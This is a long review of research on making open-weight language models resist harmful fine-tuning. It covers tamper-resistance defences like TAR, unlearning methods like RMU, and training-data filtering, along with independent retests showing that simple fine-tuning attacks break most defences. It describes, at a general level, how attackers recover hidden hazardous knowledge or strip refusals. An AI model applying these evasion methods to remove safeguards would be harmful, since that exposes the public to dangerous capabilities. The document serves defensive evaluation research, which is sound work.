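Several later methods change one part of these designs. Booster limits how much a single step of harmful fine-tuning would help an attacker, so it simulates only one step, compared with TAR's 64. CTRAP also simulates one step, but trains the model to repeat a fixed token if someone tampers with it. SDD lowers the chance that harmful fine-tuning will produce good answers. Token Buncher, which Wang and colleagues list as a 2026 paper by Feng and others, applies self-destruction to harmful reinforcement learning, which TAR and SEAM aren't designed to cover.

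*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) is about enlarging the simulated attacks. TAR's results give some reason to expect this to help, since longer simulations made the resistance last longer. They give less reason to expect protection against kinds of attack that the simulations leave out. Larger simulations would also raise computing costs, which were already an obstacle.

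Other researchers have begun to check the older designs. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt and tested seven defences, including TAR, Booster and SDD. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that TAR and SEAM are vulnerable to such attacks. Neither set of tests includes Token Buncher or the larger simulated attacks, so independent researchers still need to confirm any improvement these offer.

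## Removing hazardous knowledge: unlearning and filtered training data

TAR and SEAM make a model resist retraining. Developers can instead try to leave no hazardous knowledge in the model, either by making it unlearn a subject after the main training run or by filtering that subject out of the training data beforehand. Unlearning is usually far cheaper because it starts from a finished model, but most tests suggest that it hides knowledge instead of removing it. Filtering withstands retraining better, but only for some subjects, and only if the developer does it before the expensive part of training begins.

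### How RMU disrupts a topic

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) retrains a model so that hazardous text always produces roughly the same meaningless activations at one chosen layer, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. RMU lost most of its effect when Che and colleagues tampered with their Llama models, but *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used unlearning methods.

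The developer needs a "forget set" of hazardous text, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and a "retain set" of ordinary text. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss, which the training makes as small as possible, in this form:

average over forget texts of ‖*h*(*x*) − *c**u*‖² + α × average over retain texts of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

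- *h*(*x*) stands for the activations that text *x* produces at the chosen layer, and *h*₀(*x*) for those it produces in an untouched copy of the model.
- *u* is a random direction, a list of random numbers scaled to have length 1. It stays the same throughout the training.
- *c* sets how far along that direction the target lies.
- α sets how much weight the ordinary text gets.
- ‖ ‖² means the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

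Suppose, with invented numbers, that the layer has only two activations, *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous passage produces (1, 2), which is a squared distance of 5² + 6² = 61 from the target. An ordinary passage used to produce (3, 1) and now produces (3.1, 0.9), a squared distance of 0.02. If α is 100, the loss is 61 + 2 = 63. Training can reduce it by moving the hazardous activations towards (6, 8), as long as the ordinary ones hardly move.

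If RMU succeeds, the later layers receive the same input for every hazardous question, so they cannot give different answers to different questions. Dang and colleagues argue that this makes the model less confident about each next token, which is why it produces wrong or nonsensical text. They also found that RMU works poorly in the middle and later layers if the activations there are already longer than *c*, so their variant adjusts *c* to suit the layer.

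Li and colleagues also describe CUT, a method closely related to RMU that uses a chosen direction instead of a random one. To find the direction, they gave the model one prompt calling it a novice in a subject such as bioterrorism and another calling it an expert, then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. Pushing the model's activations in that direction should leave it with a novice's knowledge.

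On Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters, CUT lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 76.3% to 30.9% and the cybersecurity score from 45.8% to 29.2%, while MMLU fell by only 3.9 points. A program that searches for jailbreak prompts extracted hazardous answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the CUT model after 2,500 steps. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the answers from the CUT model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing.

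CUT's developers took the classifiers' failure as a sign that it had done more than mask the information. But neither test involved changing the weights, and the jailbreak test used only one prompt from each subject. CUT had also trained just three neighbouring layers, so anything the other layers stored about viruses was still there, even if the model could no longer use it. Dang and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak search fails because it improves a prompt by following the model's gradients, which RMU makes a poor guide. That doesn't protect against an attacker who can retrain the model, since they don't need to find a prompt.

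CUT also removed knowledge it should have kept. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it preserved performance in college biology and computer science, but scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, and the lost knowledge included introductory material that students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

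They proposed unlearning mainly for closed models. A company could apply it after a customer had fine-tuned a model and just before putting the model online, and could give approved virologists or security professionals the unrestricted version. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't do either of these things.

### Retraining on some facts brings back others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) ran the test that Open Philanthropy later adopted for its call for proposals. They trained a model to unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth.

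The facts had to be independent, or the model might work out the missing ones from those it relearned. Deeb and Roger used the years of 20th-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each retraining run used 628 multiple-choice questions, and each test used another 157. They did the unlearning on plain prose instead of questions, since a method that works should remove the fact itself, not just the model's ability to answer one form of question about it.

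Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Besides RMU, Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and ordinary text well, and a method that trains it on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it should keep. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

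For facts the model had learned in its main training run, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This rate is a ratio of test scores, so it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model would have recovered 45.4 of the 55 points above chance, or 83%. By either measure, most of the knowledge had remained in the weights.

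Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. With the event dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the unlearned knowledge. They also attacked a RepNoise model, and after a longer search for good settings, retraining brought it to about the same accuracy as the original.

Retraining might itself teach the missing facts or how to answer such questions. To check, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, so that one person's birth year gave no clue to another's. After retraining on four fifths of these people, a model that had never seen any of them before scored at most 31.2% on the remaining fifth, so retraining by itself added little.

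Deeb and Roger found an exception when they first taught a model the birth years of the same invented people by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it was still high for RMU. Accuracy with the first two methods was therefore also below 35%, not far above guessing. Facts learned in a short extra round of training thus seem easier to erase than those from a model's main training run. Studies that teach a model made-up facts and then unlearn them may overstate how well a method would work on real virology.

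The test can also be too lenient. A method might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, and retraining on some facts would then fail to reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by hiding some birth years while preserving others. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. Deeb and Roger were unsure how far this result would apply to more natural examples. The test does not work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

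### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a way to make unlearning last, but it takes a lot of computing power. Their first experiment helps explain why unlearning usually doesn't last. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two models' outputs were almost identical.

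When the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the imitator, which had previously learned Korean, regained it much faster than the English-only model learned it. They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So two models can behave alike and still differ greatly in how easily an attacker can retrain them, depending on what their weights originally contained.

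A developer with a hazardous model has no safe version of it for a new model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used an ordinary unlearning method to suppress the unwanted ability, and used the resulting model as a "teacher". They then trained a "student" model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gave to each next token, a process called distillation. The student learned the abilities the teacher still showed, but not the suppressed one. In some tests it resisted retraining almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

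The student has to go through something close to a full training run. To save computation, the researchers tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting from random weights, then repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α) × θ + α × β × *N*

where *N* is a random number, β sets the amount of noise and α, which has nothing to do with the α in RMU, sets how much of the old weight to discard. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2.00 and a random number of 0.5 give 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.83. A larger α made the unlearning last better but made the repair more expensive.

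At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. These figures come from small models trained to forget Korean, or multiplication and division. UNDO had less impressive results on hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model. It made knowledge from WMDP harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training data.

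Even with a saving of 20–40%, a main training run is still enormously expensive. But companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning before distillation would add little to the cost. The smaller model might then resist retraining even though the larger one did not, so a company could publish the smaller model and keep the larger one on its own servers.

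Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund supported Lee's part of the project. A search of grant titles can easily miss this charitable funding for unlearning.

### Filtering documents before training

Filtering removes hazardous text before training, so the model has no knowledge from that text to suppress later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. The models had the same design and trained on the same amount of text, so any difference between them should come from the filter.

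Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a capable AI model would be expensive, so the filter worked in two stages.

In the first stage, a simple program searched each document for keywords such as "pathogen" and kept the document if it contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents passed without further checks. The researchers had used a Llama model to compile the keywords from 24,453 scientific papers that Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning.

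In the second stage, a small language model called ModernBERT scored each document that the keywords had flagged, and the filter discarded those that scored above a set limit. The researchers had trained the model on about 198,000 examples to tell threat-related papers from ordinary biology and other text. A harmless article that happened to mention pathogens twice could therefore stay in the training data.

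The researchers trained the models on 500 billion tokens of general text, followed by a final 50 billion tokens with more specialised and instructional material. They compared two levels of filtering:

| Filter | Share of general documents removed | Share of final-stage documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: keywords only | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak: keywords, with ModernBERT checking the final stage | 8.42% | 4.96% |

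The strong filter was simpler because it removed everything the keywords flagged. The researchers deliberately let both filters discard a lot of harmless text, because they preferred losing good documents to missing bad ones. They made up the shortfall with other text.

Filtering with ModernBERT took an estimated 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. The share should fall for larger models, since a filter has to read each document only once regardless of model size. But this comparison understates the cost of filtering. The whole filtering run occupied 80 high-end processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, which would cost about $8,600 at the rate of $3 an hour assumed earlier.

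The filtered models scored much lower on questions about biological threats, with no apparent loss on subjects outside biology. When the questions showed the answer options, filtering reduced scores somewhat less than circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. The filtered models scored no better than chance when the options were hidden.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the same 24,453 papers, going through them twice. Two of the attacks changed all the weights, and the other two trained a small add-on. The filtered models resisted for the full 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as earlier defences lasted. An attack on activations was surprisingly effective when the questions included answer options, but not otherwise. The researchers suspect that it improved the model's guessing rather than its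 knowledge of biology.

They also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might do for harmless reasons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no gain in hazardous knowledge. For the medical software firm from the earlier example, filtering would avoid one of TAR's problems, because the firm could fine-tune the model without triggering a built-in trap. However, the model would still be weaker on infectious disease.

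The 10,000-step result may not apply to commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the models scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio, and did not turn them into chatbots. A stronger model might learn faster from the attacker's papers. The researchers also tested knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that better attacks probably exist.

They argue that an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good material, and point out that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure is a poor guide to an attacker's costs. Much of it presumably paid experts to write and check over 4,000 questions, whereas the papers for retraining came from PubMed, a public database of medical research. Truly dangerous instructions would be harder to find than these papers, but nobody has measured how many an attacker would need.

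O'Brien and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite the threat-related papers to include errors, then mixed the altered versions into the final stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even inaccurate biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

### Text supplied in the prompt

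A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped, because the scrambled activations stopped the models from using the abstract. But no model, even with both defences, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and supplied the text. Filtering therefore offers little protection if the hazardous information is easy to find and the attacker can connect the model to a search tool, as OpenAI's researchers did when testing gpt-oss.

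O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could read the same text without the model, so the model adds little. Their test fits this argument, since anyone could answer its questions after reading the abstract. The test does not show whether a filtered model could combine 20 papers into a working procedure, or explain to a novice why an experiment failed. Those abilities would be more dangerous than looking up an answer, and they depend partly on general reasoning, which filtering is meant to preserve.

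A company can train a closed model without hazardous knowledge and give only trusted users access to a database containing that knowledge. With an open-weight model, anyone can supply such a database.

### Why filtering seemed to fail in gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues contrast these results with those of Wallace and colleagues, who found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini even though OpenAI had halved several of gpt-oss's biology datasets. The knowledge was available as soon as the model stopped refusing, so the cuts had never kept it out.

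The most likely reason is that OpenAI removed too little data. If a developer randomly deletes half of the relevant documents, a fact that appears in ten of them has only about a one in 1,000 chance of disappearing completely. On average, the model still trains on five documents that contain it.

Model size may also affect how well filtering works. gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained, and a larger model may need fewer examples to learn a fact. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models require more thorough filtering. They also say a model might infer hazardous knowledge from harmless text that the filter lets through. A model that reasons well and knows a lot of general biology would be the most likely to do this.

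The comparison is also weaker because gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differed only in their data. If gpt-oss would otherwise have been better at biology, the cuts could have reduced its knowledge and still left it level with o4-mini. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous documents entirely, and a comparison designed to test the halved datasets doesn't show what effect that had.

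According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading companies have mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but none has explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

### Filtering parts of documents

A keyword filter keeps or discards whole documents, so it throws out useful text along with the hazardous text. It can also miss a dangerous paragraph in an otherwise harmless article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from a training set meant to be English, because English pages occasionally quoted a French sentence. They therefore filtered individual tokens.

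They tried two versions, both of which kept the surrounding text. In one, the unwanted tokens stayed in the model's input as context, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced those tokens in the input.

The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their own models, at 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to be dangerous. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving the rest of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

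Rathi and Radford expressed the effect as a slowdown, their estimate of how many times more training computation a filtered model needs than an unfiltered one to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token filtering.

That measure favours token filtering somewhat, since the method directly stops the model from learning to predict medical words. But the largest models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Their written answers to common health questions were correct a tenth as often. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times as robust to harmful fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

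The slowdown grew with model size. If that trend continued, it would ease the worry that large models learn too much from whatever a filter misses. But the largest model they trained was only about a quarter the size of those O'Brien and colleagues used. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological weapons, and a narrower subject may be harder to separate from related science. Casper and colleagues cite a case in which filtering for niche scientific topics did not work well.

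Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects. They then used the labels to train a classifier, which cost a small fraction of the main training run. Even a mediocre classifier could work if they set it to discard more text and trained the model for longer. Rathi is at both Anthropic and Stanford, so at least one company that sells closed models has an interest in such work.

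### Specialised knowledge and general behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. A model can't guess the steps of a laboratory protocol it has never read. Toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests are different because they don't require special facts.

The evidence on behaviour mostly fits. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, a project that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. Models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model has to recognise harmful material to decline it. Rathi and Radford expected the same problem with medicine, but their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model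 did.

Some researchers add or rewrite text instead of removing it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes a prompt for rewriting harmful text as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why the subject is sensitive. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to the main training data improved a model's later behaviour, with only a marginal effect on general ability. Adding text also fits easily into a developer's existing process and does not obviously require filtering. These methods may make a model better behaved at release, but a model that understands a dangerous subject still contains the knowledge, even if it tends not to discuss it.

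Hacking is a hard case for both unlearning and filtering because much of the skill it takes is ordinary programming. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning hacking knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. Casper and colleagues treat the question as open for filtering. A developer could remove manuals for particular attack tools, but a model that can read code well enough to fix a flaw can probably also find one. Filtering is therefore best suited to specialised subjects that few legitimate users need, such as making a virus more transmissible.

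### Who can do the filtering

TAR and RMU start from finished weights, so a university team can apply them to any open-weight model. Only the organisation that runs a model's main training can filter the data used in that training. An outside funder can develop a better filter and give it away, but the model's developer has to agree to use it before training starts.

By a rough estimate, each model that O'Brien and colleagues trained needed nearly $50,000 of computing, so a charitable research grant can pay for several. The rule of thumb used earlier for Inkling gives about 2.3 × 10²² operations per model. A high-end processor completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take roughly 16,000 hours, and the estimate assumes a price of $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues also had help in kind from the cloud company CoreWeave, which donated processors for developing the filters, and from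 a British academic computing cluster, which ran the attacks.

On the same assumptions, training Inkling would have cost about $23 million, excluding salaries and failed attempts, or about nine times the roughly $2.5 million in identified unlearning grants. Checking Inkling's 45 trillion training tokens with the filter that O'Brien and colleagues used would cost about $700,000, or 3% of the training cost, if the filter's cost rises in proportion to the amount of text.

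A charity or government could cover that sum, which would reduce the private cost *c* in the earlier example. It would be harder to compensate the developer for customers it might lose because the model is weak in virology, or for the risk that a filter removes too much data and spoils an expensive training run. The developer would also have to let someone inspect its training data or attack the finished model, since the funder otherwise couldn't tell whether the filter had worked.

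The money would not help with models that already exist. If a developer left virology knowledge in a model, nobody can remove it without training a replacement or distilling the model on a very large scale.

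## What happened when others tested the defences

A developer that has already trained its model cannot go back and filter the training data, so it may hope to protect the finished model with a method such as TAR or RepNoise. Both methods' inventors reported encouraging results, but when other people tested such defences, ordinary fine-tuning broke most of them. TAR did slightly better than the others, but it removed much of the model's general ability.

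### Repeating the inventors' own attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), a team from Princeton and Google, attacked the published RepNoise and TAR models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The team was hardly hostile to such defences, since one member, Peter Henderson, was the lead author of *Self-Destructing Models*. They mostly used attacks that the inventors had said their defences could withstand. They also checked their set-up with both groups of inventors and, at the TAR group's request, used a newer TAR model for most of the tests.

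Rosati and colleagues reported that their RepNoise model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their software always presented the examples in the same order and picked the model's most likely next word, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, changing nothing else. The published results fell within the range of those runs, so Rosati and colleagues had reported them accurately. But in two of the three versions of the attack, the most successful run left the model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama model.

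The same thing happened with TAR. The team repeated three 1,000-step attacks from the original evaluation, again five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two failed completely and the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In its most successful run, each attack raised the score above 60%, not far below the original model's 70%.

A defender who runs each attack once can easily miss one that works only some of the time. Suppose an attack works in one run out of five (an invented figure). The defence then has an 80% chance of looking sound in a single test. But an attacker needs only one success, and extra runs are cheap. Five tries give a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵), and ten give an 89% chance.

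### Small changes that altered the result

Qi and colleagues also ran the RepNoise attacks with widely used training software instead of the inventors' own code, and the defended model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. The same switch made the attacks on TAR more reliable. One attack on TAR that had occasionally failed succeeded consistently after a slight change to the fine-tuning.

The team then looked into why TAR had stopped some attacks. In those cases, retraining became unstable in its first few steps, and the researchers suspect this damaged the model. Most of the protection disappeared when training stayed stable. TAR may therefore have worked partly because the attackers in its tests retrained the model badly. A developer shouldn't rely on that, since people who fine-tune models professionally already try to keep training stable.

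Researchers exposed one of TAR's weaknesses without any retraining. The usual WMDP test uses whichever of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability. On that test, the first published TAR model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. When the researchers put the questions in an ordinary chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies, the score rose above 45%. The model had evidently kept much of the knowledge but stopped choosing the right letter.

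The second TAR model no longer had this weakness, but it responded poorly to harmless biology questions, and its general ability fell more than the original tests had suggested. TAR also made the model answer some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused. Testing only on WMDP and MMLU would have missed most of these side effects.

Qi and colleagues also objected to how Tamirisa and colleagues summarised their results. Of the 28 attacks in the first TAR paper, 20 fine-tuned the model on the same collection of biology text in slightly different ways. Only two trained a small add-on, the kind of attack that broke the defence, and those two barely affect an average over all 28. For example, if 26 attacks leave the score at 28% and two raise it to 68%, the average is only 31%, but any sensible attacker would use one of the two and get 68%.

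Their last objection was to the word "unlearning". They argued that if a model has really lost some information, training it on text that lacks the information should not bring it back. Yet training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model regained much of its knowledge of hazardous biology after training only on text that Tamirisa and colleagues had selected as safe for the model to know.

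The TAR result is harder to interpret than the RepNoise one. Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that their supposedly safe text contained a lot of hazardous material. If the outside team used the uncleaned text, the model may have relearned some of the biology from it instead of recovering knowledge it had kept. But Deeb and Roger controlled for this in their relearning tests and also found that most of the knowledge remained after unlearning.

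### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The retest helps explain why Tamirisa and colleagues lowered the number of fine-tuning steps they claimed TAR could withstand from thousands to hundreds. Because of the bug they corrected, the model had in effect been trained against the same data orders used in their test attacks. This fits the outside team's finding that the attacks often succeeded once the data was shuffled.

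The bug does not explain every failure. In the first version, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that attacks with small add-ons defeated TAR. They predicted that future work could easily fix this, but the final version did not.

The AI Safety Fund recommended the TAR paper to applicants a month before the outside retest corrected its claims, so those who read it that autumn probably had no independent evidence to check it against.

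### Tampering as a method of evaluation

Che and colleagues, whose results for RMU and TAR appear in the first table above, proposed tampering as a more rigorous way to evaluate models in general. An evaluator who tested the RMU model only with prompts would have missed 23 points of the WMDP-Bio score that tampering could recover.

Their figures for TAR are more puzzling. The best tampering attack reached only 36%, whereas Qi and colleagues passed 60% using attacks from TAR's own evaluation. The two teams may have attacked different versions of TAR, but the gap between their results also suggests that outside teams can miss weaknesses, just as a defence's inventors can, especially if they try only a few attacks or don't tune them.

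### TamperBench's attacks on 21 models

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench in 2026 partly because inventors had been testing their defences in incompatible ways. They compared the tests used for four well-known defences, including TAR. None of six common measures of safety or general ability had been used for more than one of the four, so a reader could not tell from the papers which defence was best.

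TamperBench applies the same nine attacks to every model. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, to imitate a company that damages the safeguards by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, and these include training in several languages and training on examples that use techniques from jailbreak prompts. The remaining attack alters the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

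The main comparison covered 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already published with defences added.

The researchers tuned each attack to each model. For each pairing, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful. With 21 models and nine attacks, that comes to 7,560 runs. Tuning the attacks is much closer to what a determined attacker would do than running a handful of fixed ones.

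They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to apply their 10% limit on lost general ability. When they dropped the limit and maximised harmfulness alone, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, at least one attack succeeded against every model. Each of the 21 models had a top harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

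The most effective attack used examples modelled on one type of jailbreak. It produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples did almost as well, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained a small add-on. A defence that blocks only unusual methods would achieve little, because attackers could use plain fine-tuning instead.

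Ordinary training after the main run did not consistently protect models either. Qwen models that received it were somewhat less harmful after malicious attacks than their counterparts without it. Llama models that received it were more harmful than their counterparts, seemingly because the extra training had improved the quality of their answers, including the harmful ones.

The results probably also apply to larger models. In a smaller experiment with 30 combinations of settings per attack, fine-tuning raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. In both cases the attacker used only 64 harmful examples.

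### How the defences did in TamperBench

Only two of the five published defended models showed any improvement over the undefended model. One used CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, and the other used TAR.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst harmfulness after any attack | MMLU-Pro before attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 18% |

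CRL helped only with accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the CRL model's harmfulness averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. The medical software firm from the earlier example might welcome that, since CRL barely reduced the model's general ability. Under malicious attacks, average harmfulness was 0.85 with or without CRL.

TAR held up best against malicious attacks, but it badly hurt the model's performance. Even before any attack, the model defended with TAR scored 27 points lower on MMLU-Pro than the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 of those points to answers that weren't in the requested format and the other 19 to wrong answers.

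The low score also affects how to read TAR's 0.76. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting point, so an attack could leave the TAR model scoring as little as 16% on MMLU-Pro and still count as a success. The model's harmful answers may then sound convincing but be less useful in practice than those of an attacked model that never had the defence. But attackers don't need the TAR model if they can download the undefended one for free.

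The researchers then rebuilt seven defences that change a model before release: TAR, CRL, Booster, SDD, CTRL, RSN-Tune and T-Vaccine. They added each one to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings its inventors recommended.

- For Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended figure on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
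- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

A defence can fail such a test because the testers set it up badly. To check for this, Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for Booster and for another research group's version of TAR. Harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 in every case under a full-strength attack with a small add-on.

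The defences had more success against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. With better settings, Booster reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the better settings also did less damage to general ability.

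A customer who hides a few harmful examples in a short job on a company's fine-tuning service faces similar limits. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps or to dilute the data. The defences may therefore be more useful to companies that sell fine-tuning than to the public that open-weight models put at risk, and those companies already have a commercial reason to pay for them.

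TamperBench measures whether a model refuses, but TAR's best results were for hazardous knowledge, so the retest by Qi and colleagues is better evidence about those results. TamperBench's main results also depend on one measure of harmfulness, which agreed only moderately with three others (correlations of 0.54 to 0.71). Because some differences between defences are as small as 0.04, another measure might rank them differently, though it would be unlikely to show that any of them succeeded.

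### Attacks that need no retraining

Most of these tests assume that the attacker retrains the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to harmful retraining is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or activations at much lower cost.

These attacks are not always the most effective. In TamperBench, altering the activations of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters caused a comparatively mild increase in harmfulness. But a developer that spends its whole budget on making retraining difficult may leave its model open to easier attacks, as happened with the first TAR model, which answered questions in an ordinary chat.

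### Why inventors and outsiders get different results

A review by Casper and colleagues, as summarised by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by others support resistance to only several hundred. Differences in the size of the steps are unlikely to explain a gap of ten times or more.

The two groups share some members, including Casper, an author of both papers. He and O'Brien also worked on the filtered models, which compete with the defences that did badly. The durability study is more independent, and its results support the same conclusion.

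This is partly because defenders train their models against a narrow set of attacks. TAR did best against attacks similar to those in its training, and attacks using small add-ons, which its training had not included, broke it. A developer can train against more attacks, but each one takes more computation, and an attacker who can read the paper will look for one the developer left out.

Inventors also choose their own tests. Tamirisa and colleagues settled on many of their attacks early in the project and added others that broke an unfinished version of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but they then used the same attacks to measure how good it was, after making changes in response to some of the results. A defence will usually do better on such a test than on one its inventors have never seen. Shared benchmarks help only until inventors start designing defences to pass them.

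The most basic cause is that the knowledge is often still in the weights. RepNoise and TAR both aim to remove or disrupt harmful information, yet training on harmless data brought much of it back. Restoring access to that knowledge is much easier for an attacker than teaching the model the subject.

Researchers who study images altered to fool AI systems have also repeatedly broken defences published at leading conferences since at least 2017, often by changing the attack only slightly. Qi and colleagues draw on that experience to recommend testing each defence with attacks designed for it, repeated runs and several measures of safety. They also want inventors to say exactly which attacks a defence should withstand, following the example of the safe industry, where one common rating means that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes.

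Outside testers have biases too, because a team that breaks a well-known defence can publish the result, while a team that tries and fails may not write it up. Published tests by outsiders could therefore make defences look somewhat weaker than they are. This bias explains TamperBench's results less convincingly, because TamperBench tested a range of defences in the same way and reported those that partly worked as well as those that failed.

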